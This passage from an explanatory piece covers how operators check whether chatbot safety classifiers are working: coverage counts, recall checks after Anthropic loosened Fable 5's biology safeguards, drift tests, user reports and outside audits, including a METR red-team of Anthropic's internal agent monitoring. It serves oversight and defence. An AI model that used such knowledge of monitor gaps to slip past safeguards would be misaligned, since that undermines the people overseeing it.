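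Counting the conversations that the classifier has scored is more direct. If the chatbot handled 10 million conversations and the classifier scored 9.4 million, 600,000 went unchecked, and the company can learn this before anyone writes something harmful. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends this kind of comparison, using records created by an independent service. It also recommends that a safeguard's log always keep running when the safeguard is switched off. With that separation, Anthropic's reviewers could have seen what the classifiers would have flagged while nothing was being blocked.

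A fall in flags can result from a planned change rather than a fault. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a baseline in June, reporting that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic deliberately cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. An alert about the drop would still have been correct, and someone would then have had to match it to the planned change.

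A planned fall in the number of flags can still increase missed harm. If flags drop by 85% and no correct ones are lost, at most 15% of the old flags were correct. In the example of 10 million conversations, 30% of the flags, or 6,000, were correct. The same cut would leave only 3,000 flags in total, so at least half of the correct ones would be lost. Anthropic changed both its classifier and its definition of what to block, so its old and new flags don't measure the same thing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says Anthropic verified that the retrained classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content. Any operator that loosens a classifier needs a similar check, with recall figures from before and after the change.

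### Telling drift in the classifier from drift in the traffic

A slow decline in flags is harder to notice than a complete stop. Suppose monthly flags fall from 20,000 to 15,000 over half a year. The classifier may have become worse, users may have changed how they write, or fewer people may be in danger.

The operator can distinguish a change in the classifier from other causes by running the classifier every week on a fixed set of labelled conversations. If its decisions on that set change, the classifier has changed, perhaps because a supplier upgraded the model or somebody moved a threshold. If it used to flag 270 of 300 harmful conversations and now flags 255, the operator can read the ones it no longer flags and see what they have in common.

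If the classifier still makes the same decisions on the same conversations, a shift in its scores means the traffic has changed. The operator can compare the distribution of scores with the previous month's by language, age group and product. The share of high scores could fall because many new users want help with homework, which makes nobody less safe, or because teenagers have adopted a new code word for self-harm and the classifier is missing more of them. Scores alone can't distinguish the two, so people have to read a fresh sample of unflagged conversations.

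The fixed set also becomes less informative over time. Its language dates from the year it was collected, and a classifier's developers may eventually train on it, by accident or to improve their figures. A perfect weekly result then means only that the classifier still handles the old cases. Adding newly confirmed misses to a second, growing set keeps the test relevant, and the original set is still needed to compare results over time.

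### Reports, appeals and outside audits

Appeals help an operator find false alarms but not missed harm, because people appeal when they notice an action against them, such as a ban, and a miss leads to no action. Appeals also leave out some false alarms, since somebody who sees an unnecessary helpline banner will probably just close it.

User reports can reveal misses, including kinds of harm that no policy covers. But a person in crisis is unlikely to fill in a form, and a teenager who wants the harmful answer has a reason not to report it. If 1% of the 3,000 missed conversations in the example led to a report, the company would receive 30. It couldn't estimate the total from those 30 without knowing the reporting rate, and a rise in reports might only mean that the form had become easier to find.

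A confirmed report is most useful when the company uses it to search its records for similar conversations. The company can also find out which stage failed and add the case to its tests, but all of this requires someone to read the reports.

An outside auditor can ask questions that people inside the company have stopped asking, and preparing for the audit can also uncover missed harm. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts that led to the fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

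An audit covers only what the auditor agrees to examine. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report while the contractor platforms still lacked their classifiers. It had access to passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and to answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned the automation of research, so nobody could have expected it to find a gap in the biological safeguards. To find such gaps, an auditor needs a list of every way people can reach the model and the freedom to choose which ones to test.
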